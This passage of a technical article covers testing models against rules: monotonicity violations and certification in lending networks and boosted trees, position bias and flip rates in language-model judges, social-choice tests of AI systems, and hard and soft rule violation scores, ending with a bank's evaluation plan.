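| German credit | 2 | 2% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Income, ten US states | 2 | 5% | 26% | 10% |
| Census income | 3 | 5% | 26% | 4% |
| Synthetic | 2 | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| Heart disease | 4 | 49% | 50% | 27% |
| Reoffending | 4 | 61% | 87% | 46% |

The two worst tasks are the ones with four rules, partly because an input fails if it breaks any of them. The low failure rate for German credit is reassuring for real applicants, but in every task the networks failed more often on unusual inputs. The results also varied a lot between training runs. For reoffending, the failure rate on test cases had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across runs, so a single trained network could have had almost any failure rate.

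These networks were trained by federated learning, in which several data holders train copies of a network and a server averages them. Federated learning doesn't explain the violations, because networks trained on pooled data also violated the rules, on 49% of the input range for census income and 83% for reoffending.

The percentages are based on the slope of the score, which can be wrong without changing the decision. If an applicant's score falls from 0.80 to 0.79 as income rises, the slope is wrong but the loan is still approved. Sharma and Wehrheim count only pairs where the predicted class gets worse, so their results can't be compared directly with these percentages.

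Accuracy did not indicate that monotonicity violations were increasing. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On census income data, AUC peaked after six of the 40 training rounds and then slowly declined, while violations rose from 19% of the input range after the second round to 34% at the end.

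Monotonicity can't be measured by taking pairs of real people from a labelled test set and counting how often the one with the higher income gets the lower score, because the two people also differ in other ways. Someone with a higher income and far larger debts may deserve a lower score. On census income, a network that was monotone by construction got 29% of such pairs "wrong", the same as an ordinary network. The lowest rates, 6% to 15%, came from networks that were trained on this measure and violated monotonicity almost everywhere.

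Similar figures for boosted trees and tabular foundation models are hard to find. Tabular foundation models are large networks already trained on many tables, which can make predictions for a new one with little or no further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tests them on predicting loan default and lists regulatory constraints among the demands they may not fully meet.

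The closest measurements come from *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026), where models predict the probability that a person has survived up to various times. This probability can never rise with time, but the predictions sometimes did. With five time steps, TabPFN violated the condition in 2.8% of test cases, by 0.01 on average in those cases. With 20 steps, MITRA violated it in 9.1%, and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, did worse than both foundation models. These violations are over time, so they don't show how often a higher income would hurt a loan applicant.

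*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) plots how the predictions of an unconstrained boosted-tree lending model (XGBoost) change with one feature at a time. The curves for late repayments and credit scores both move in the wrong direction in places, but the paper doesn't count these violations.

### What it costs to enforce monotonicity

Developers can penalise wrong slopes during training, as Li and colleagues do, or choose a design that cannot produce them. The simplest such design for a network controls the signs of its weights. Take a network with one hidden layer, where a is an increasing function:

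f(x) = Σ_k v_k · a( w_k · income + u_k · age + b_k )

The output's slope in income is Σ_k v_k · w_k · a′(…). If every v_k and w_k is zero or positive, no term can be negative, so higher income never lowers the output. The weights u_k can have any sign, so the network can still fit a rise and fall with age. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* makes its network monotone by replacing the relevant weights with their absolute values. The network mixes three shapes of increasing function, because with only ReLU, the most common one, the output could curve upwards with income but never level off.

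Averaging the parameters of networks that are monotone without the sign restriction can produce a network that isn't monotone. The study gives two one-unit networks, relu(2x) and −3·relu(2 − x), neither of which ever decreases. Averaging each of their three parameters gives −relu(x/2 + 1), which decreases for every x above −2. Averaging networks that follow the sign restriction preserves monotonicity, because an average of non-negative weights is non-negative.

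Penalties removed most violations, but their effect depended on which inputs they covered. In all 30 comparisons at equal penalty strength, penalising slopes only at the training examples left more violations across the whole input range than penalising them at random inputs as well. Penalising only random inputs left more violations among the test cases. On the reoffending data, 22% of test cases still had violations even at a high penalty, compared with 2% when the penalty also covered training examples.

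Any loss in accuracy from the slope penalties or the monotone network was too small to measure. AUC stayed within 0.005 of the unconstrained networks on every task. Choosing the penalty strength partly on AUC helped produce this result, but AUC was also flat across strengths from 0.1 to 1,000. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that read a sequence of past events. A monotone version had no violations on the tested grid, and its AUC differed from that of the best unconstrained network by between −0.0004 and +0.0023 in five settings.

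Koklev gives the most detailed figures for lending, having trained three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) on five public datasets, with and without monotonicity constraints. The figures show the percentage by which each measure gets worse with the constraints on, so a negative figure is an improvement. Each range covers the three programs. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so it also reflects how accurate the probabilities are.

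| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Cost in AUC | Cost in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |

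Requiring monotonicity barely reduces predictive performance on the two large consumer datasets. The Lending Club result is especially useful because the test loans date from 2017 and 2018, later than all the training loans. The German test set has only 300 cases, and none of the differences measured on it is statistically significant.

AUC alone can understate the performance lost by requiring monotonicity. On the Polish data, AUC fell by only 2% to 3%, but the Brier score worsened by about 13%, and a measure that concentrates on the rare bankruptcies worsened by 14% to 16%. These larger losses would matter to a bank that sets prices or reserves from the predicted probabilities. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* relies mainly on AUC, so it could miss a similar loss, and its monotone network did have less consistent results on measures that depend on a cut-off.

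Koklev attributes the Polish result to the large number of constraints relative to the amount of data. Koklev also trained XGBoost with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a better credit score could only raise the predicted risk. On Give Me Some Credit, this increased the loss in AUC from 0.2% to 21.2%, which is good evidence that the original directions were right. On the Polish data, the loss was only 1.6 times as large with the reversed constraints as with the intended ones. Another possible cause of the Polish result, then, is that some of the 41 financial ratios don't consistently raise or lower risk, in which case a model that obeys the constraints is wrong about some companies.

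If removing slopes in the wrong direction hardly changes a classifier's AUC, then AUC is not a useful test for such slopes in unconstrained models.

### What a certificate proves

A formal certificate of monotonicity proves that, throughout a stated range of inputs, changing one listed feature never moves the output against the direction listed for that feature. The model can still be inaccurate, and the listed directions can still be wrong.

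The certificate also assumes that all other features stay fixed. Many loan models use both income and the ratio of debt to income, and a raise changes both. A certificate for income alone compares applicants with the same ratio, so the one with the higher income also has more debt. Certifying both features solves this, because a raise can be treated as an increase in income followed by a decrease in the ratio, and neither step can make the outcome worse.

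Testing gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. If none of 10,000 random inputs has a wrong slope, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the inputs in the range do. In *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, the best penalty method searched for violations during training and added those it found to the penalty. For every network trained this way, the upper limit on the violation rate was 0.19% or lower.

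For each method, the study ran a targeted search for violations in 51 combinations of a trained network and a rule. It found real violations in 63% of the combinations for the best penalty method, compared with 78% for networks trained without a penalty. The slopes at these points were clearly wrong, between −0.10 and −0.19 on the logit scale. The penalty had made violations very rare, but most combinations still had some.

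For the remaining combinations, the researchers tried to prove that no violation existed. Their program divides the input range into boxes and calculates the lowest slope that could occur in each. If that slope isn't negative, the box is proved safe. Otherwise, the program splits the box and tries again. With 30 seconds per rule, it could not certify any network trained with a penalty, and on average it proved a quarter of the input range safe. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 units. Another exact method did not finish within 90 seconds per rule in preliminary runs. The researchers did not try more computing time, better bounds, or training designed to make the proof easier, any of which might succeed.

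A violation of monotonicity is easy to confirm once someone has found the two inputs, but proving that a network has no violations is much harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that this problem is co-NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Certifying that small disturbances can't change a network's output is equally hard, so the same solvers apply. Networks with sigmoid units are even harder to check, which the paper gives as the reason existing checkers avoid them. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the problem remains co-NP-complete even when every input is 0 or 1.

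The worst case doesn't arise if the network's design guarantees monotonicity. The one-line argument about slope proves this for a network with restricted signs, whatever its size. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* certified all 51 combinations for its monotone network this way. The same restriction would suit a voting network that takes scores. Each candidate's logit could depend positively on that candidate's own scores and negatively on the rivals'. A higher score for the winner would then raise the winner's logit and could not raise anyone else's. This would also fix the problem left by penalising only the winner's own probability.

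A model that sums the outputs of decision trees is monotone if every tree is monotone, so each tree can be checked separately. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies this to a model that predicts whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The property to prove is that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. Giving a solver two copies of the whole model and having it search for a violation took 480 seconds. Checking each of the model's 100 trees took less than a second per tree, and together these checks proved the property for the full model.

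The shortcut can prove that a model is monotone, but a failed check doesn't prove that it isn't. If one tree goes down by 1 at some point and another goes up by 2 at the same point, the sum is still monotone there, although the first tree fails its check. The method is therefore best suited to models trained with constraints, where every tree is supposed to be monotone by itself. It is worth running even on those, because Sharma and Wehrheim found violations in two constrained LightGBM models that 1,000 random tests had missed. The fault must have been in either the software or its settings.

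## Language models that choose between answers

Developers often use one language model to judge the outputs of others. The judge reads a question and two answers, then replies that the first or the second is better. It is therefore a classifier with two labels, "first" and "second", which refer to positions in the prompt. Neutrality requires the judge to pick the same answer when the two answers swap positions, so if it picked the first before the swap, it must pick the second after it.

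Two answers can be shown in only two orders, so running the judge once in each order checks a pair completely, provided that the judge always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and the flip rate is the share on which it doesn't. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of language-model judges, reported swap consistency and found that most judges favoured the first answer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges and found that the same judge could favour different positions on different tasks.

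### What 90% accuracy can hide

Suppose a judge picks the right answer in both orders on 80% of pairs and always picks the first answer on the other 20%. If the test shows the answers in random order, the right answer comes first in half of that 20%, so the judge's accuracy is 80% + 10% = 90%, but its swap consistency is 80%. A second judge that is right in both orders on 90% of pairs and wrong in both orders on the rest also has an accuracy of 90%, but its swap consistency is 100%.

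The first judge's accuracy also depends on the order of the answers in the test. It scores 100% if the right answer always comes first and 80% if it always comes second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a standard way of loading RewardBench, a popular set of test pairs, always puts the better answer first. They randomised the order instead.

If every pair has one right answer and the judge can't call a tie, a flip means that the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. Let R be the share of pairs on which it is right in both orders, and f the flip rate. Its accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is

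A = R + f/2

The flip rate therefore can't exceed 2(1 − A), the same limit as for a voting network tested with a single renaming. The first judge reaches this limit, with a flip rate of 20% and an error rate of 10%. *J1* (2025) and *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) report R as "consistent accuracy". R is 80% for the first judge and 90% for the second.

A judge can be swap-consistent and still be wrong, just as a voting network can be neutral and still elect the wrong winner. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers. On pairs where the judges chose the same answer in both orders, they were right 60% to 69% of the time, and so wrong 31% to 40% of the time. On pairs where swapping the order changed their choice, they were right 47% to 51% of the time when judging in one order. That range had to be close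 to 50%, because a judge that changes its choice is right in exactly one of the two orders.

### Position effects and random variation

A judge may also change its verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges from two model families changed some verdicts between identical runs even with the "temperature" set to 0, which is meant to remove this randomness.

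Random variation produces flips even without a position effect. If a judge picks answer X over answer Y with 90% probability, whichever comes first, its verdicts in the two orders disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

To separate the two causes, let p be the probability that the judge picks the first place when X is there, and q the probability that it picks the first place when Y is there. Without a position effect, q = 1 − p, so p + q − 1 measures the effect. It is 1 for a judge that always picks the first answer and −1 for one that always picks the second. A flip occurs when the judge picks the first place twice or the second place twice, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two identical runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) in one order and 2q(1 − q) in the other. Subtracting the average of these from the flip probability gives

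flip rate − disagreement between identical runs = (p + q − 1)²

Swapping thus produces at least as many changes as repetition does, and any excess is due to position.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. The summaries covered 200 Guardian science articles and were all cut to about a tenth of the article's length. For 50 of the articles, the researchers ran every comparison three times. The table covers prompts that put the summaries before the article and require a choice. The first two columns of figures come from the repeated runs and the last two from the full set.

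| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Flip rate, lowest to highest of three runs | First place picked twice | Second place picked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.3–46.7% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42.3–46.3% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31.0–32.7% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 20.7–26.0% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's flips are due to position. For GPT-OSS-120b, random variation could explain more than half of the flips, which split almost evenly between the two positions, as random flips would. The remaining 6 to 11 points suggest position effects that favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

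The position a judge favours also depends on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 twice picked whichever summary came first on 52.3% of pairs, and twice picked whichever came second on 1.0%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

### Are newer models more consistent?

Norman and colleagues give the broadest comparison of accuracy and consistency. In March and April 2026, they tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench and 350 from JudgeBench. The MT-Bench labels are experts' preferences between open-ended answers. They measured flip rates for 17 of the judges, including those below.

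| Judge | Released | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench flip rate | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 80.9% | 12.7% | 67.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 7.8% | 75.1% | 18.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0% | 18.9% | 64.5% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 84.3% | 7.4% | 81.7% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 95.6% | 2.2% |
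| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 92.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 3.5% | 96.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 11.4% | 81.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78.8% | 13.7% | 69.6% | 19.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 82.8% | 18.1% | 86.8% | 15.6% |

On JudgeBench, newer models are clearly more consistent than their predecessors, and the best two flip on about 2% of pairs. Results on MT-Bench are mixed. Claude Sonnet improved, but GPT-5.4 flips more often than GPT-4.1, and MiniMax M2.7, the newest of the 21 models, has one of the highest flip rates. Some of the increase for GPT-5.4 may be random variation, since its choices also match slightly less often across identical runs.

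In the MT-Bench columns, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2.7 differ by 0.2 points in accuracy, but MiniMax M2.7 flips more than twice as often, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the fault. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't reveal it either. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of all the judges, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, but also the highest flip rate there.

Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the same models might do better with it on. A judge with a low flip rate on one task may have a higher one on another. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot replies that contained advertising, and the most consistent judge changed its verdict on 24.4% of comparisons. In one experiment in *mimeo* (2026), Grok 4.6 had a swap consistency of 60% on a question about quality and 93% on one about alignment. Scores from tests that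 allow ties, like these two, aren't directly comparable with scores from forced choices, because the consistency expected by chance depends on how often the judge calls a tie.

### When flips do little harm

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, object to using the overall flip rate to choose a judge. They are interested in ranking many texts, and use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text i a strength θ_i and puts the probability that i beats j at

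1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

If two texts differ in strength by 0.1, the stronger one should win 52% of the time, so a flip is weak evidence of a bad judge. If they differ by 3, the stronger one should win 95% of the time, and a flip is probably an error. Most flips occur on close pairs, where they hardly affect the ranking.

Six judges ranked 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. Over the 12 combinations of judge and collection, swap consistency (how often a judge picks the same text after the order is reversed) correlated at 0.56 with the accuracy of the judge's ranking, which was not statistically significant. Consistency on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps correlated at 0.90. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, flipped on 78% of pairs of reading texts, always by picking whichever text came first. Yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at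 0.68, about as well as the ranking from GPT-5.4-nano (0.69), which flipped on 22%.

This is possible because every text appeared first equally often, so the position effect cancelled out. The remaining pairs, which were mostly far apart, contained enough information to rank the texts.

Twelve data points are too few to show that overall consistency is useless, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their test could miss a moderate correlation. Their argument also depends on combining many comparisons. If someone acts on a single verdict, such as which of two grant applications to fund, a flip means the order of the applications determined which one was funded.

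### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders of the two answers and average its probabilities. Suppose it gives answer X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and 30% when X comes second. The average is 60%, so X wins whichever order the tester starts with. Averaging over renamings of the candidates makes a voting network neutral in the same way. If the judge gives only verdicts, a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

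Averaging the two orders does not always make the judge more accurate. For the judge that always picks the first answer on 20% of pairs, combining the verdicts leaves 80% of pairs right and 20% tied, and breaking the ties at random gives 90% accuracy again. *Joint Consistency* (2026), which uses pairwise judgments to choose among a model's sampled solutions, reports 97.1% accuracy with both orders and 96.8% with one. Averaging can lower accuracy if some runs fail. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge Qwen3.6 lost 67 pairs it had judged correctly in the first order, because the swapped run gave no valid output.

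An average also doesn't show which pairs received verdicts that depended on the order. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) therefore lists those pairs separately, as comparisons the judge cannot resolve.

Averaging over both answer orders does not remove faults unrelated to position. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer has perfect swap consistency. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of their summaries, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. Afterwards it still won 57%, although the average difference in length between winner and loser had shrunk to about one word.

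Random variation also remains, though more runs reduce it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result with 95% probability. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so these figures may include position effects.

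With three or more answers, the tester also has to choose which orders to average. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each answer in each place once, but *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) proves that averaging over such rotations doesn't remove some order effects. Suppose a judge gives A extra credit whenever the list, read as a circle, runs A, B, C. All three rotations have that circular order, so the average keeps the credit. The three runs also agree with each other, so comparing them doesn't expose the fault, but adding a reversed order such as CBA does.

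Yuan and Yuan tested this on exam questions with six options. For one model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaging predictions over six rotations of the options left 13.5% of the order-related variance, while averaging over six orders that included reversals left 5.2%. Across seven models, the better set of orders raised accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, and one of the significance tests missed the threshold they had set in advance.

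Another approach is to let the judge answer "Equal". By itself, this raised the share of order-dependent results in six of the eight combinations that Zarei and colleagues tested. With the article placed first, DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate rose from 53% to 70% when the prompt offered the option, even though the model almost never used it. Results improved when the judge wrote an analysis of each summary, then compared the summaries on four separate criteria with "Equal" allowed. The share of order-dependent results was then 44% to 65% lower than with separate criteria alone. But the judges picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of the comparisons, and on more than half they answered "Equal" twice. Answering "Equal" twice counts as consistent, so a judge that always did so would have perfect swap consistency without ever identifying a better summary.

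### AI systems as social choice functions

Swapping answers tests how a judge treats the answers, but not how an AI system treats the people its output affects. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose to test that as well, by treating a deployed system as a social choice function, which chooses one outcome on the basis of many people's preferences. They write the system as

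f(X, P_1, …, P_n) = Y

X is an input (such as a user's question), P_i is what stakeholder i has asked of the system, and Y is the output. For a fixed X, the stakeholders are the voters and the possible outputs are the alternatives.

The example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want to feature prominently. A student who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot lists three computer science degrees. The tester then asks how well that reply meets the stakeholders' requests.

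Anonymity would require the output to stay the same if two stakeholders exchanged requests. Bachmann and colleagues warn that a system that ignores everyone, so that f(X, P_1, …, P_n) = f(X), is trivially anonymous. They also warn that anonymity may be the wrong requirement, because a system can affect some people much more than others, and those more affected may deserve more weight.

They therefore turn to participation, which here means that nobody loses by stating their preferences. (Their printed formula reverses the two outcomes, but their explanation is clear.) A tester runs the system once with all the requests, then once for each stakeholder with that stakeholder's request left out, and checks whether the stakeholder likes the first output at least as much as the one made without their request. The score is the share of checks passed. With ten stakeholders, each input takes 11 runs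 and gives ten checks.

An output violates the Pareto principle if the system could have returned another that every stakeholder likes at least as much and at least one likes more. Nobody can list all the possible outputs of a chatbot, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest two partial tests. The first samples other possible outputs and counts how often one of them is better in this sense, though it can miss violations if the sample is poor. The second compares the output only with the one the system gives when it receives no requests. If that one is better, taking the stakeholders' requests into account made the output worse.

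These tests can miss a system that ignores everyone. Such a system never violates participation and always passes the second Pareto test. The first Pareto test can detect it only if the sample contains something better than what it returned. A more direct check would be to change all the requests and compare how often the output changes with how often it changes between identical runs.

Bachmann and colleagues report no experiments, and they note that the scores would depend heavily on the choice of test inputs. It is also hard to tell which of two outputs a stakeholder prefers from only a sentence such as "Include scholarship opportunities and admission requirements." They suggest methods such as reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences. If testers used a language model as the judge instead, its position effects would distort the score. For example, if they used the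 judge that always picks the first answer on 20% of pairs, and always showed it the output produced without the stakeholder's request first, the test would show participation violations in 20% of checks even for a system that had none. Running each comparison in both orders, and counting it as a tie when the judge's choice changes, would remove these false violations.

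## What evidence a high-stakes use should require

A family database must never list someone's sister as their wife. It will often list a child's mother and father as married to each other, but not always. A test that counts every violation equally treats an impossible answer the same as an ordinary exception. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) therefore separates hard rules, which allow no exceptions, from soft rules, which allow some, and its Rule Violation Score treats them differently.

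In one paper's opening example, the database records that Alice is Bob's mother, Christopher is Bob's father, and Alice is Daniel's sister. Two models must predict Alice's spouse, who is Emmanuel. One predicts Christopher and the other predicts Daniel. Both are wrong, so they get the same accuracy score, but only the model that predicts Daniel breaks the hard rule that siblings cannot be spouses.

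### How the Rule Violation Score works

Each rule has a condition and a conclusion. For example, if X is Y's sister and Y is Z's father, then X is Z's aunt. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find every case in the recorded facts where the condition holds and the facts either confirm or refute the conclusion. The share of refuted cases is d.
2. Add one of the model's predictions to the recorded facts and look at the cases that involve it. Do this separately for every prediction. The share of refuted cases over all predictions is p.
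3. For a hard rule, the score is the number of refuted cases from step 2, ideally zero. For a soft rule, the score is p/d.

If the records contradict a soft rule in 1% of cases and the predictions contradict it in 3%, the score is 3. The model's overall hard score is the average of its scores on the hard rules, and users can give some rules more weight. The calculation doesn't need the correct answers. For simple if-then rules, a program writes the database queries, and the scoring took 10 seconds to 10 minutes per benchmark.

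On its own, the share d can also expose a badly written rule. Delplanque and colleagues deliberately included the rule "if Y is X's son, then X is Y's father". The records contradicted it in 47% of cases, since X may be Y's mother.

By default, a rule counts as hard if the records never contradict it. This is risky for decisions about people. Suppose a bank's loan officers used to mark down older applicants. The bank's records would contradict the rule against this, so the default would make the rule soft. A model that marked down older applicants just as often would score 1, the same as the records. Users can override the default, and they should do so when the rule is a legal duty.

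*Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (2023) describes a method that extracts rules from training data and counts how often models violate them. One extracted rule limited the Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness, to the range doctors accept. Data can suggest good rules, but people still have to decide which ones allow exceptions.

The ratio p/d can also be misleading when d is tiny. A rise from d = 0.01% to p = 0.5% gives a ratio of 50, while a rise from 20% to 40% gives a ratio of 2, although the second rise adds about 40 times as many contradictions per case. A report should therefore give p and d as well as the ratio.

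### Similar accuracy, different compliance

Delplanque and colleagues used three benchmarks. Family has kinship facts and 37 rules, FB15k-237 has general knowledge and 509 rules, and DV3F has French property sales and four soft rules that similar properties sell at similar prices per square metre.

In Family and FB15k-237, the models fill in missing facts by ranking possible answers. A model scores 1 on a question if it ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. Its accuracy is measured by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of these scores over all questions. The table gives averages over five runs.

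| Benchmark | Model | MRR | Violations per hard rule | Soft-rule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | AnyBURL | 0.973 | 5.9 | 2.24 |
| Family | CompGCN | 0.912 | 426 | 38.1 |
| Family | UniKER | 0.874 | 62.5 | 16.3 |
| FB15k-237 | ExpressGNN | 0.49 | 5.6 | 0.97 |
| FB15k-237 | CompGCN | 0.33 | 47.7 | 0.99 |
| FB15k-237 | AnyBURL | 0.32 | 1.1 | 0.98 |

On FB15k-237, CompGCN and AnyBURL have almost the same MRR and soft-rule scores, and each puts the right answer in its top ten 51% of the time. They differ clearly only on hard rules, which CompGCN violates more than 40 times as often. This is unsurprising, because AnyBURL makes predictions by applying explicit rules and CompGCN is a neural network.

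The hard-rule score is a count, so it also depends on how many cases a model's predictions create. On one Family rule about brothers, CompGCN had 1,160 violations in 4,626 cases (25%) and UniKER had 35 in 3,158 (1.1%). On the rule about aunts, CompGCN did better, with 6 violations in 662 cases (0.9%) against UniKER's 27 in 1,013 (2.7%). Someone who cared mainly about aunts would choose the wrong model if they relied on the average.

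The property benchmark shows a smaller difference in the same direction. GraphSAGE predicted prices slightly more accurately than Rel-LLM, which includes a language model, but had a worse soft-rule score (1.17 against 0.91).

Because the score adds predictions to the records one at a time, it can't detect two predictions that contradict each other. For example, "Alice is Emma's mother" and "Emma is Alice's mother" may each fit the recorded facts. Delplanque and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The published score also doesn't measure monotonicity, because testing for it requires comparing a model's outputs on two versions of an input. The distinction between hard and soft rules still applies and helps determine how much evidence a rule needs.

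### Rates, searches and guarantees

For a soft rule, a sampled violation rate with its uncertainty interval is usually enough, because some violations are acceptable. For a hard rule, a low rate is weaker evidence, because one confirmed violation shows that the model breaks the rule. A directed search may find such a violation, while a guarantee shows that none exists.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it can miss | Main cost |
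|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled rate with an interval | How often violations occur in a stated population | Rare violations, and violations outside that population | Many runs of the model |
| Directed search | That the model breaks the rule, if the search succeeds | Violations that a different search would find | Computing time and expertise |
| Guarantee by construction or proof | That the model has no violations in a stated input range | Wrongly chosen rules, and faults outside the model | A restricted design, or a proof that may never finish |

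Sampling requires many tests when violations have to be very rare. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below v, a tester needs about 3/v tests with no violations.

| Tests, none with a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate | Possible violations in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

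Most of the voting scores are based on 400 profiles. Even if a sample of that size showed no violations, the true rate could therefore be as high as 7,500 in a million decisions. Three million tests that each compare two outputs take six million runs. A small loan model can do that cheaply, but a language model at one cent per run would cost $60,000.

A sampled rate also assumes that cases arrive at random, but a loan broker who can submit many versions of an application may deliberately find a violation and exploit it. Directed searches give better evidence about this risk, and they can find violations that sampling misses, as Sharma and Wehrheim's did on two constrained models. As with regret in auctions, the result depends on the search settings, so finding no violation means little unless the tester also reports the settings and the computing time.

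A guarantee is the strongest evidence, but it covers only the part of the system it was proved for. Suppose a lender sends applicants with incomes below $50,000 to one scorecard and everyone else to another, and each scorecard has been proved monotone in income. An applicant earning $49,000 gets 620 points on the first scorecard, but a raise to $51,000 would move them to the second, where they would get 600. Both proofs are correct, but the system as a whole is not monotone. The guarantee has to cover everything between the application form and the decision, including any software that fills in missing values or picks a scorecard.

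Testing the complete system on sampled inputs is worthwhile even when the model inside it has a certificate, because these tests take little effort and can catch mistakes in the surrounding software.

### An evaluation plan for a lending model

Suppose a US bank plans to use boosted trees to approve or refuse a million personal loan applications a year. The bank should write down its rules and decide which are hard before it tests the model. Otherwise, it may be tempted to call a rule soft after the model violates it.

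| Rule | Kind | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering a batch of applications changes no decision | hard | A design that scores each application separately |
| Fewer late payments never turn an approval into a refusal | hard | Monotonicity constraints, with a separate check of every tree |
| A higher income with the same debts never turns an approval into a refusal | hard | The same |
| Marital status alone never changes a decision | hard | A design without marital status as an input |
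| An applicant aged 62 or over does at least as well as an identical younger one | hard | A design without age as an input, or a test of every younger age |
| Borrowers with two years of punctual payments repay their next loan | soft | A comparison with repayment records |

The Rule Violation Score suits the last rule. If 4% of such borrowers defaulted in the past and the model predicts default for 8%, the score is 2. The bank should find out why, but the higher rate may be justified, for example if a recession has begun since the records ended.

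The hard rules need a different test. The tester changes one fact in an application, updates any input that depends on it, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and runs the model again.

For boosted trees, the bank can check every possible income for a given applicant, because the output changes only at the trees' cut-offs. If changing the applicant's income could cross 150 cut-offs, directly or through the debt ratio, 151 runs cover every income. The only error left in the measured rate is then sampling error.

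#### Whom to test

The axiom tests should include applicants whom the bank refused, because they are the people a violation is most likely to have harmed. Accuracy tests usually have to leave them out, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid, but an axiom test doesn't need repayment records.

An overall rate can hide a serious problem for a small group. A rate of 0.1% means 1,000 violations in a million applications. If all of them fall on a group that makes up 1% of applicants, 10% of that group is affected. To show that the rate is below 0.1% in each of ten groups, the bank needs about 3,000 tests per group with no violations, or 30,000 in total.

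The bank should test the model on a sample of unusual but possible applications as well as on past ones, since a new advertising campaign or a recession can bring in different applicants. It should report the results for the unusual applications separately, because a model may violate monotonicity more often on unusual inputs, as the networks in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* did.

#### What to report beside accuracy

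Suppose the bank leaves age out of the model and gets these results for three of its rules:

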